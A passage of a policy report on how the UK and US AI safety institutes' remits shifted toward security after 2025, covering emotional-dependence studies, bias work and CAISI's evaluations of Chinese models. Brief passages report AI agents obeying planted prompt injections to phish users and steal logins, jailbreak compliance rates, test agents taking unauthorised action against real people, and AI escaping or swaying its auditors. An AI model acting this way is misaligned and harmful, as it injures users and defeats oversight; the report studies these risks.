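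At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People felt sadder each week about the conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. They wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with addiction. Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, and a month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to people's mental or social health.

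The effects were modest, and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The study is therefore better seen as an early warning than as proof that chatbots are addictive. But many people are exposed. A third of the participants in the longer trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to behave more like someone seeking a relationship. Separately, the AI Security Institute found that negative posts on a Reddit forum for users of the companion app Character.AI rose sharply when the service was down, and that some users described symptoms of withdrawal.

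### The Challenge Fund and critical overreliance

The institute also pays outside researchers to study societal harm. It opened its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The UK government's press release presented the funded research as critical to national security. But that summer, the institute's *Navigating the uncharted* named four societal priorities that the fund would support: critical overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system.

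Critical overreliance means relying too much on AI for decisions on which many people's safety or livelihoods depend, such as how to run an energy grid, a supply chain or a telephone network. The guidance for the earlier grants described two ways this could go wrong. Operators might act on incorrect outputs because they have stopped checking them, or the AI might suddenly become unavailable when nobody is ready to manage without it. The danger is greater if many organisations use the same few models, because one fault could then affect all of them at once.

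Financial instability is a similar problem. If AI agents trade in the same markets and respond to one another, they could make prices more volatile and help cause a crash, even if each agent does what its owner wants.

The institute said it had chosen risks that current or near-term AI could make serious and that its staff could realistically track and reduce. It was also interested in monitoring AI's effects on jobs and public information, and the use of AI in schools, hospitals and the justice system. The institute did not mention discrimination, which could easily come up in any of those settings.

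### The record up to late 2026

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has a section on societal impacts, including political persuasion and emotional dependence, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The section covers only effects closely linked to AI's abilities, not more "diffuse" economic and environmental ones, according to the BBC's *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*.

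The AI Security Institute continued some research on harm to society. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its public posts, includes a February 2026 pilot study of how much AI speeds up common office tasks. In April the institute posted research on how the wording of a question affects a chatbot's tendency to flatter the user. A partnership with Microsoft in May covered societal resilience as well as dangerous capabilities, and in June staff published a test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. The institute labelled one post "Human Influence" before it was renamed and four afterwards.

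None of the 15 later posts on the list, from July to 26 October 2026, is mainly about harm to society. They cover hacking, biology, the control of AI agents, and testing methods. At least two concern an incident in which AI agents that the institute was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, which must have occupied many staff. It is too early to call this a retreat, because the list is incomplete, with no post about the June 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders, and four months is a short time in research that depends on recruiting thousands of people.

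The table compares the main societal subjects before and after the renaming.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | February 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory bias | Two experiments for the Bletchley summit; a possible grant topic | No study in the public record; absent from the research agenda and the fund's priorities |
| Privacy | An early priority on paper | Grants for outside research; no place in the agenda |
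| Misinformation and elections | Voter survey carried out; a possible grant topic | Voter study published, under "human influence" |
| Persuasion | A minor part of testing for autonomy | Experiments with more than 80,000 people |
| Emotional dependence | Survey on humanlike chatbots | Month-long trials; a funding priority |
| Overreliance on AI | A possible grant topic | A funding priority, under "societal resilience" |
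| Jobs | A possible grant topic | Outside grants and a small productivity study |

### Did "security" change the questions?

There is much to support the view that "security" was mostly a label, and that a broad research programme continued under it. Summerfield, who had led the work before the renaming, was an author of the main studies published after it. Not all of those studies were left over from the old institute, since the 2026 persuasion experiments used models that did not exist in February 2025. Ministers also let the institute fund research on union workers and wearable devices, even though they had just described it as a national security body.

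The competing view is that the new remit changed which questions about society the institute could ask. The subjects that did well are those that researchers can also describe as security threats. Gausen, for example, argued that human influence matters because it can contribute to other dangers, including loss of control, since an AI system trying to escape might need to talk somebody into helping. Hackenburg and colleagues mentioned scams, disinformation, and AI systems that could sway the people who audit them. These are good arguments, and there is no reason to doubt the researchers' sincerity. But it is much harder to make such an argument about a program that rejects a qualified applicant because of her name, which is a real injustice to her but puts nobody else in more danger.

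The institute's staff still compare groups of people. In the 2026 experiments, they divided participants by demographic, political and psychological traits, and found that AI's advantage over humans held in nearly every group. Such comparisons show who is easier to persuade, which is useful to anyone defending the public against manipulation. The 2023 career-advice experiment instead tested whether a model treated some people worse than others. To report a result like that, staff have to judge what counts as unfair treatment, which Kyle had said was not their job.

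On balance, the label explains most of what happened to societal research, and discriminatory bias is the one subject where the remit seems to have mattered. Even there, ministers confirmed a choice that researchers had already made for their own reasons, though the remit made it harder for the institute to return to the subject. Staff could fairly easily rerun the career-advice test on each new frontier model to see whether models still steer poorer teenagers away from diplomacy, but nothing in the institute's public record suggests that they have.

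## What did the United States change in 2025?

Over six months in 2025, the Trump administration repealed President Biden's main order on AI, reportedly planned to fire much of US AISI's staff, renamed the institute, and gave it a new list of tasks that left out individual rights. The new list covered fewer kinds of harm than the old one but included jobs that Biden had never given the institute. Britain's ministers explicitly excluded bias from their institute's work, but the Trump administration never gave US AISI an equivalent instruction.

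### The instructions Trump inherited

When Donald Trump took office in January 2025, US AISI was working from two main texts. The Commerce Department's vision of May 2024 included a loose commitment to individual rights. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, listed in the policy database AGORA as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), was more exact. It made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release.

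Biden named four subjects for those tests: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". He assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. The institute was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, if companies cooperated. Its checks would include whether a model could act maliciously by itself or automate the development of other dangerous models.

In the memorandum, Biden also wanted the testing to address risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties "as appropriate", with privacy, discrimination and bias, and freedom of expression among his examples. This was more specific than the vision's mention of individual rights, but "as appropriate" allowed the institute to do very little about these risks. Security testing was therefore already central to the American remit before Trump returned, while testing for bias was optional.

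### Two executive orders in January

On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 AI order. It was one of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", not AI. He also told his national security adviser to review all Biden-era national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

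The repeal did not abolish US AISI, as Meyer pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025). It did end the requirement that companies share safety data with the government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute lost no powers of its own, because it had always relied on voluntary agreements.

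Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

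President Trump did not define ideological bias, but his administration has mostly used the term for a progressive slant in what AI systems write. This differs from discriminatory bias, since a chatbot that praises one party's policies and criticises the other's has a political slant even if it treats all its users alike. Some critics may also see a developer's attempt to remove racial stereotypes from a model as adding a slant.

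In the same order, Trump told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's AI order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, which put US AISI at risk if officials regarded it as an obstacle. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

### The staff cuts of February and March

The US AI Safety Institute was in a weak position in early 2025. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. The administration did not include the institute's staff in that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

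On 19 February two news organisations reported that NIST was about to dismiss some 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* gave the number as 497 and described US AISI as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious, reporting that the institute's staff "could also face cuts" and that officials had not yet made a final decision on numbers.

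The administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, typically people in their first year or two in a job. Most of US AISI's staff were on probation because the institute was new. Axios could not establish whether officials were targeting the institute's work or the people who were easiest to fire. The reported plan at least partly supports the second explanation, because it would also have removed well over half the staff running Biden's subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing and research, though Trump's officials did not much like that programme either.

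The actual cuts were about a seventh of the reported number. NIST dismissed 73 people on 3 March, including 42 it had hired under the semiconductor law, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). None of the 73 were technical staff, Axios (2025) reported. Neither outlet gave a figure for US AISI, but its model testers presumably kept their jobs.

Meanwhile, several advocacy groups had defended the institute, mostly by citing national security and competition. Brad Carson, the president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called cuts at NIST "a gift to China" in Meyer's report. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. None of the defenders Meyer quoted mentioned bias. They may have thought security arguments were most likely to persuade this administration,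 although there is no evidence that these arguments saved the staff.

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

At his confirmation hearing in January, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, praised the scientists at NIST, the institute's parent agency. He said he wanted a "light-touch" approach to AI built on standards, like the government's approach to cybersecurity, and he wanted the rest of the world to follow American standards.

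Some members of Congress were already trying to take "safety" out of the institute's name. In February Representative Jay Obernolte said he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and earlier legislation to rename it had bipartisan support. The planned name still included "safety" as late as 29 May, when Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

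Five days later Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He set out its remit in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which gives CAISI six tasks:

- write guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security;
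- assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI;
- coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against burdensome regulation, and help to secure US dominance of international AI standards.

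CAISI stayed inside NIST. The acting director confirmed this a week later in slides for an advisory committee (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*). The table compares CAISI's remit with what the Biden administration had asked for in the vision and the October memorandum.

| Subject | Biden administration, 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
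| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Testing before and after release | Testing, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Individual rights | In the vision; bias tests "as appropriate" in the memorandum | Absent |
| Synthetic content | In the vision | Absent |
| Human oversight and autonomous AI | In both texts | Absent |
| Adversaries' AI | Absent | Assess its abilities and spread; look for hidden dangers |
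| Foreign governments | Build a network of AI safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology |
| Standards | Develop better measurements and tests | Develop voluntary standards; secure US dominance abroad |

The part about testing was hardly new. Biden's officials had written "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy" in the memorandum, and Lutnick's officials wrote "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They apparently kept the first three items in order and dropped the fourth. Lutnick's wording still allows work on autonomous systems, since "such as" introduces his list as examples, but "demonstrable" could discourage research on dangers that nobody has yet shown in practice. He also left out bias without forbidding work on it, whereas Kyle had explicitly excluded it. For a small staff with plenty of other work, the practical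 effect may have been much the same.

These omissions narrowed the remit, and the additions redirected it toward foreign technology and foreign governments, the main subjects of three of the six tasks. Looking for backdoors, hidden features that let somebody control or disrupt a system, is ordinary security research, and a government has good reason to do it before foreign models spread through American companies. But the instruction to resist foreign regulation is trade diplomacy rather than the study of any risk. Biden's officials had also wanted American leadership in AI, but in 2024 NIST described the institute's international role as working with its foreign counterparts, which it planned to bring together near San Francisco later that year.

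The last task could also conflict with the others. If CAISI found that an American model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, foreign governments might cite the finding as a reason for stricter rules, which CAISI was supposed to guard against. Its staff would then have a motive to be careful about publishing the finding, even though they would not have to suppress it.

### Censorship and national security

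In the same statement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no examples. The complaint is puzzling as a description of US AISI, which could not regulate anybody and tested models only with their developers' consent. In his next sentence, Lutnick promised that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". The next day, Paulo Carvão, a Harvard fellow and former IBM executive, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

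The complaint makes more sense if Lutnick meant Biden's AI policy as a whole. By "regulations" he may have meant the reporting requirement in Biden's order, which Trump had already repealed. What he meant by "censorship" is less clear, but the memorandum may explain it. Although it was about national security, it listed discrimination, bias and freedom of expression among the things to test for. Someone who thinks the government tests chatbots for bias to make developers change the chatbots' answers could easily see this as a speech policy disguised as a security policy. Biden's officials could have replied that the tests were voluntary, and that they had listed freedom of expression as something to protect.

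Although the tests are voluntary, officials can pressure companies without any legal power. The Senate Commerce Committee shared this concern in a report that refers to CAISI by its new name. The committee proposed a way for social media platforms to report "jawboning", informal pressure from officials over what they publish. It also wanted Congress to enact safeguards against CAISI curtailing speech before considering any new federal AI regulation. The committee still did not fully trust the institute, even though Lutnick had removed individual rights from its remit and "safety" from its name.

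### What the AI Action Plan added

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. More than a dozen of the recommended actions involve CAISI, according to AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Many repeat or expand on items in Lutnick's list. CAISI would lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, working with the models' developers and drawing on other agencies' expertise. The risks now included nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. CAISI would also assess adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy.

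The plan also gave CAISI new tasks. CAISI was to help write technical standards for high-security data centres, and to work with defence and intelligence agencies to protect American AI developers from hackers and disloyal insiders. It was also to help prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services, publish guidance for federal agencies that wanted to test AI systems themselves, and hold meetings at least twice a year for people who design such tests. The administration asked CAISI and other agencies to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers, but the plan included no budget for any of this.

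One task partly restored the subject of autonomy, which Lutnick's June statement had left out. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research for the American military, would start a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would cover interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (keeping AI systems within the limits people set) and robustness (withstanding attempts to trick them). All three matter to people who worry about loss of control. The administration gave a different reason, that the military cannot rely on systems whose behaviour it cannot predict. Researchers could do much the same work for either purpose, so the government had turned away from the subject less than the June statement suggests.

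The administration also returned to the issue of synthetic content, but did not assign it to CAISI. It asked NIST to consider turning its existing programme for evaluating deepfakes into a formal guideline, mainly to help courts deal with faked evidence. This suggests that officials still cared about AI-generated fakes but thought a part of NIST other than CAISI should handle them.

The treatment of political speech changed most. The plan directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's "talking points", and to publish the results where appropriate. This is quite close to testing for political bias, since staff would have to ask models about contested subjects and judge whether the answers were slanted. The plan gave CAISI no equivalent task for American models, where the administration intended to address ideological bias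 through its purchasing rules. The administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks.

By July, CAISI had far more to do than in June, and probably more separate jobs than Biden had ever given US AISI, although its remit covered fewer kinds of harm than US AISI's had.

### Continuity or new priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the June announcement. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's press release, Carson described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and said that this reflected support from both parties, industry and the public. ARI also credited the first Trump administration with starting NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI. Carson had defended NIST's staff in February and now wanted Congress to give CAISI enough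 money and authority. Whether or not he was right about the continuity, he had a reason to stress it, since Republicans would find it harder to cut a body they regarded as partly their own.

A month later Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, took nearly the opposite view. They argued that the government was shifting its priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. They saw in this the influence of companies such as OpenAI, which had suggested in March that the government turn the institute into a single "front door" for AI developers. They also complained that officials had ignored civil society. They found that, among the 10,068 public comments on the coming Action Plan, close to 94% of those from civil society focused on safety, responsible AI and the public interest,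 while 41% of those from large technology companies favoured faster development.

Those figures are weak evidence about the institute because the comments were about AI policy in general and came from people who chose to write in. The "front door" is also weak evidence of a new direction. Biden had made US AISI the "primary" point of contact for developers in October 2024, five months before OpenAI's proposal, and Lutnick used almost the same phrase for CAISI.

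The text supports Carson on testing. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements, the three main subjects of Biden's security tests, and its place within NIST. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons also address catastrophic harm, so Carvão and colleagues overstate the contrast when they associate concern about catastrophic threats only with the older word "safety".

But the text supports Carvão and colleagues on priorities. The phrase "core mission" is accurate only if bias, synthetic content and human oversight were never part of the core. It also does not account for the institute's new tasks of opposing foreign regulation and reporting how many people were using Chinese models, which nothing in the 2024 vision suggested.

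Carvão's first reaction, on 4 June, fits the text better than either of these accounts. He thought CAISI kept some of the institute's core objectives, with a strong emphasis on security and industry standards. The social side of AI safety, he said, was "clearly out of fashion". He found it reassuring that the administration still cared about standards, and urged Congress to write the body's mission into law and fund it permanently.

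## What happened to American government work on bias?

American officials kept working on bias after Trump's return, but mostly on different kinds than before. NIST asked its research partners to reduce ideological bias, Trump made political neutrality a condition of federal AI contracts, and CAISI measured how often Chinese models repeat their government's propaganda. Earlier work on discriminatory bias survives most clearly in passages of a NIST guide that the agency has been ordered to revise.

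### Three problems called bias

Discriminatory bias is the easiest kind of bias to test for. Researchers change one detail about a person and keep the rest the same, as a British company did when it put different names on nearly identical CVs. They do not need to know the ideal ranking of the candidates, because a name should not change it.

Ideological bias is harder to measure, because people with different politics disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Few real cases are as clear as a chatbot that praises one party's policies and criticises the other's. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's answers deviate from those of several other models, which requires no definition of neutrality. But this method cannot detect a slant that all the models share, and a model that deviates from the others may be right.

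A foreign government's propaganda can also turn up in a model's answers. A Chinese model might, for example, refuse to discuss the 1989 killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square, or repeat the official account. Testers can often check such answers against the historical record. They can also use matched questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs 32 questions sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party with similar ones about events elsewhere. It matches Tiananmen with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. A model that discusses Kent State but not Tiananmen is not just avoiding violent subjects. In 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored only the question about China, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 questions neutrally.

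### The new agreement for research partners

US AISI worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, whose members sign a research agreement with NIST. In early March 2025, three months before Lutnick renamed the institute, NIST sent members a new version of the agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a copy of a Wired article, reports that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed from the agreement the development of tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from.

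Smith (2025) points out in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* that the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs. Smith considers the change short-sighted and argues that discriminatory bias is a scientific matter. That is right about the measurement, since whether a model ranks equally qualified people differently is a question of fact. Deciding which differences are unfair takes a value judgement, but so does deciding which answers are politically neutral, so NIST did not remove value judgements from the agreement. If anything, it replaced a subject that has fairly good tests with one that has much weaker tests.

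It is unclear how much research this affected, or whether it ended any projects, because as of May 2026 NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The agreement covered only work with the consortium, so members could presumably go on studying fairness by themselves. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* describes an instruction to remove all references to the three terms from partners' objectives, which would go further than editing a list of skills. By April, Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners, according to Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*.

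### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order itself, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is more restrained. It requires agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it is nonpartisan and does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

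Trump gave three examples of what he wanted to stop, without naming the developers. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Pope and Vikings, when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. A third generated a statement that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

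Only the answer about misgendering is a clear case of ideological bias. The pictures of Vikings were inaccurate, whatever the developer's motive. The refusal to celebrate white people was discriminatory bias, which a tester could confirm by changing one word in the request. Trump included "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" in his definition of DEI in AI, so in principle an agency could cite the order against a model that treated Black job applicants worse.

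In practice, the order might also discourage work on that problem. Trump's definition of DEI covers the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which many researchers use to explain why AI systems discriminate. A developer who adjusts a model to offset past discrimination in its training data might reasonably worry about breaking the neutrality rule. Biden had warned in his AI order that irresponsible use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes Trump's view as the inverse of Biden's. That description is fair about emphasis but omits Trump's explicit objection to discrimination.

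The neutrality rule is weaker than Trump's rhetoric about it. It bars developers from "intentionally" building in partisan judgements, so a slant that a model picks up accidentally from its training data does not seem to break it. Even deliberate judgements are allowed if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), its specifications or its own test results. Trump did not require anyone to measure how slanted a model is.

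He gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue guidance on applying the order. The guidance had to allow for technical limitations, leave companies some freedom in how they complied, and make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. Under new contracts, a company that broke the rules and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time would have to pay for removing its model.

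Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. But purchasing rules can affect that market, because a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may find it simplest to change the model for everyone. The order gave CAISI no part in these rules. NIST reports that CAISI has since agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems in federal purchasing. That work could eventually involve CAISI in judging neutrality.

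### The unfinished revision of NIST's risk framework

The Action Plan's instruction to NIST about its AI risk guidance covered references to climate change as well as to misinformation and diversity. The main document concerned is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. More than 240 organisations helped NIST write it over 18 months.

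NIST does not appear to have released the revision. On 21 August 2026, 13 months after the instruction, NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still carried a notice that a new version was in progress, and there seem to have been no reports of its release since. The 2023 text remained online, and in July 2026 its core still recommended in a heading that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when managing AI risks, the kind of reference that NIST had orders to delete.

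NIST continued to work on the framework despite the delay. According to its overview of the framework, it published a concept note for a supplement on critical infrastructure in April 2026. The overview also still listed the 2024 supplement on generative AI. Staff may have found the revision difficult or had more urgent work, and there is too little evidence to say they were resisting it.

Even a complete revision of the framework could keep its advice on discriminatory bias. The framework lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, alongside safety, security and privacy. The administration's instruction did not mention fairness or harmful bias. NIST could delete the heading on workforce diversity and leave the advice on fairness alone, because that heading is about who manages the risks, not what AI systems do to people. Officials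 will probably not interpret the instruction that narrowly, since NIST had already dropped "AI fairness" from its agreement with research partners. For now, companies can still find official American advice on discriminatory bias.

### How CAISI scored Chinese propaganda

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models under the Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with universities and other agencies.

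Most of the evaluation concerned ability, cost and security. The gap in ability was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions an attacker planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

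CAISI tested the models for propaganda by asking them 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

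The underlying percentages are fairly low. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek V3.1 went along with misleading party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The gap was roughly twofold in English and at least fourfold in Chinese. An American company that uses DeepSeek in English should therefore worry much more about hijacked agents than about propaganda.

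In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, and published the results in December. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question. If CAISI scored DeepSeek in the same way, DeepSeek's figures are shares of talking points, not shares of answers as Ticong describes them. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the September ones because CAISI had since added questions and talking points.

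The method requires somebody to judge which party claims are misleading, and somebody (or some program) to judge whether an answer agrees with them. Both judgements are easy for a well-documented massacre but harder for foreign relations, where a claim about a territorial dispute may be partly true or a matter of interpretation. The American models' scores of 2–3% suggest how often the test would flag answers from a model with no known bias towards the party.

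Independent research supports the general finding but complicates the explanation. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* compared DeepSeek-R1 with other models on 100 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China. R1 deviated from the other models in all ten categories. A version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not, which suggests that the censorship depended at least partly on how people reached the model. But CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own computers and still found some censorship, so part of it must be in the models themselves. The two projects used different questions and scoring, which may explain the difference. The audit also compared R1 mostly with Western models, and its results might have been different with Chinese ones.

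Lutnick presented the evaluation as a victory, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His job includes promoting American products, which is a reason for caution about a comparison his department publishes between American and Chinese ones. But CAISI's later work suggests that its staff did not simply report what he wanted to hear. The September evaluation had found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than the best DeepSeek model, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found that the Chinese model was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

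The May 2026 evaluation included no scores for propaganda. CAISI may have published them elsewhere or left them out of a shorter study. The government's fear that Chinese open models would carry Chinese political ideas to their users was also becoming less pressing, at least for companies able to build their own models. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes how CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of models, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model refused sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China. CTGT wanted to see whether its new model would do the same, and Semafor reports that the results undercut the government's fear.

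### The "bias" group in the new consortium

The best evidence that work on bias continued is the consortium that NIST relaunched on 29 May 2026. One of its six task groups is called "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", or BENGAL, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, which is now the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium concentrates on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American technology.

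NIST said the group's work was intended to support the use of language models for intelligence analysis, ExecutiveGov reported, though the group's name might suggest that it studies discrimination. The group shares its name with a research programme at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, and the two probably have similar aims.

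Bias was a large part of that programme in 2023. The draft description, IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), listed bias in models' outputs first among four topics and mentioned demographic, ideological and cultural bias. IARPA wanted objective ways to measure such bias and ways to make models produce contrasting views of the same event. Even then, its concern was that a slanted answer might mislead an analyst. That is a good reason to study bias, but it has little to do with whether a model treats a job applicant or a hospital patient fairly.

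IARPA's current description, *BENGAL*, no longer includes bias. The three remaining topics are false or ungrounded answers (hallucinations), leaks of sensitive information, and unreliable or deliberately corrupted sources. The change may have had nothing to do with politics, since IARPA collected proposals in early 2024, when Biden was president, and may have funded the best ones regardless of topic. NIST's group could still choose to study demographic bias, but its name is weak evidence that it does.

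The consortium has more clearly preserved security research than work on bias. NIST (2026) said it was restarting the earlier consortium's group on chemical and biological security to share methods for measuring what AI can do in those fields.

### Who now makes the value judgements?

On this evidence, the American government's work on AI still involves contested questions of value, but the Trump administration changed some of the questions and who handles them. Biden's officials had wanted US AISI's testing to address discrimination "as appropriate". Under Trump, CAISI judges which statements about China are misleading, while purchasing officials and the companies themselves deal with the political slant of American models. In Britain, Kyle had said it was not for his institute's scientists to decide what counts as bias, but the Trump administration was willing to let its own scientists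 make a similar kind of judgement about Chinese models.

A focus on security could partly explain why the government treated propaganda and discrimination differently. A hostile state could use a popular model to mislead millions of people, and few Americans would object to a test for that. But security does not explain Trump's order on "woke AI", which exempted national security systems where appropriate and applied mainly to ordinary government software. Nor does it explain why NIST asked its partners to work on ideological bias when it could have dropped bias altogether.

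The replacement was also incomplete. CAISI developed a score for propaganda and published results for named models, but the administration set no comparable test for ideological bias in American models. CAISI's published results for DeepSeek and Kimi also don't measure whether the models treat people differently by race or sex. In November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still included "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems in the institute's remit and still did not mention discriminatory bias.

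## Which risks fall outside a security remit?

The 2025 remits most clearly leave out harms that involve no attacker and no threat to the state, such as discrimination by a hiring program. Britain's remit still covered loss of control. It became doubtful whether the American one did, at least until AI agents began to act outside their limits during tests in 2026. Abuse of AI by a government or company to gain power over people is harder to classify, because neither country told its institute whether to study it.

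The table applies the British texts of February 2025 and Lutnick's statement of June 2025 to five imagined cases.

| Case | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
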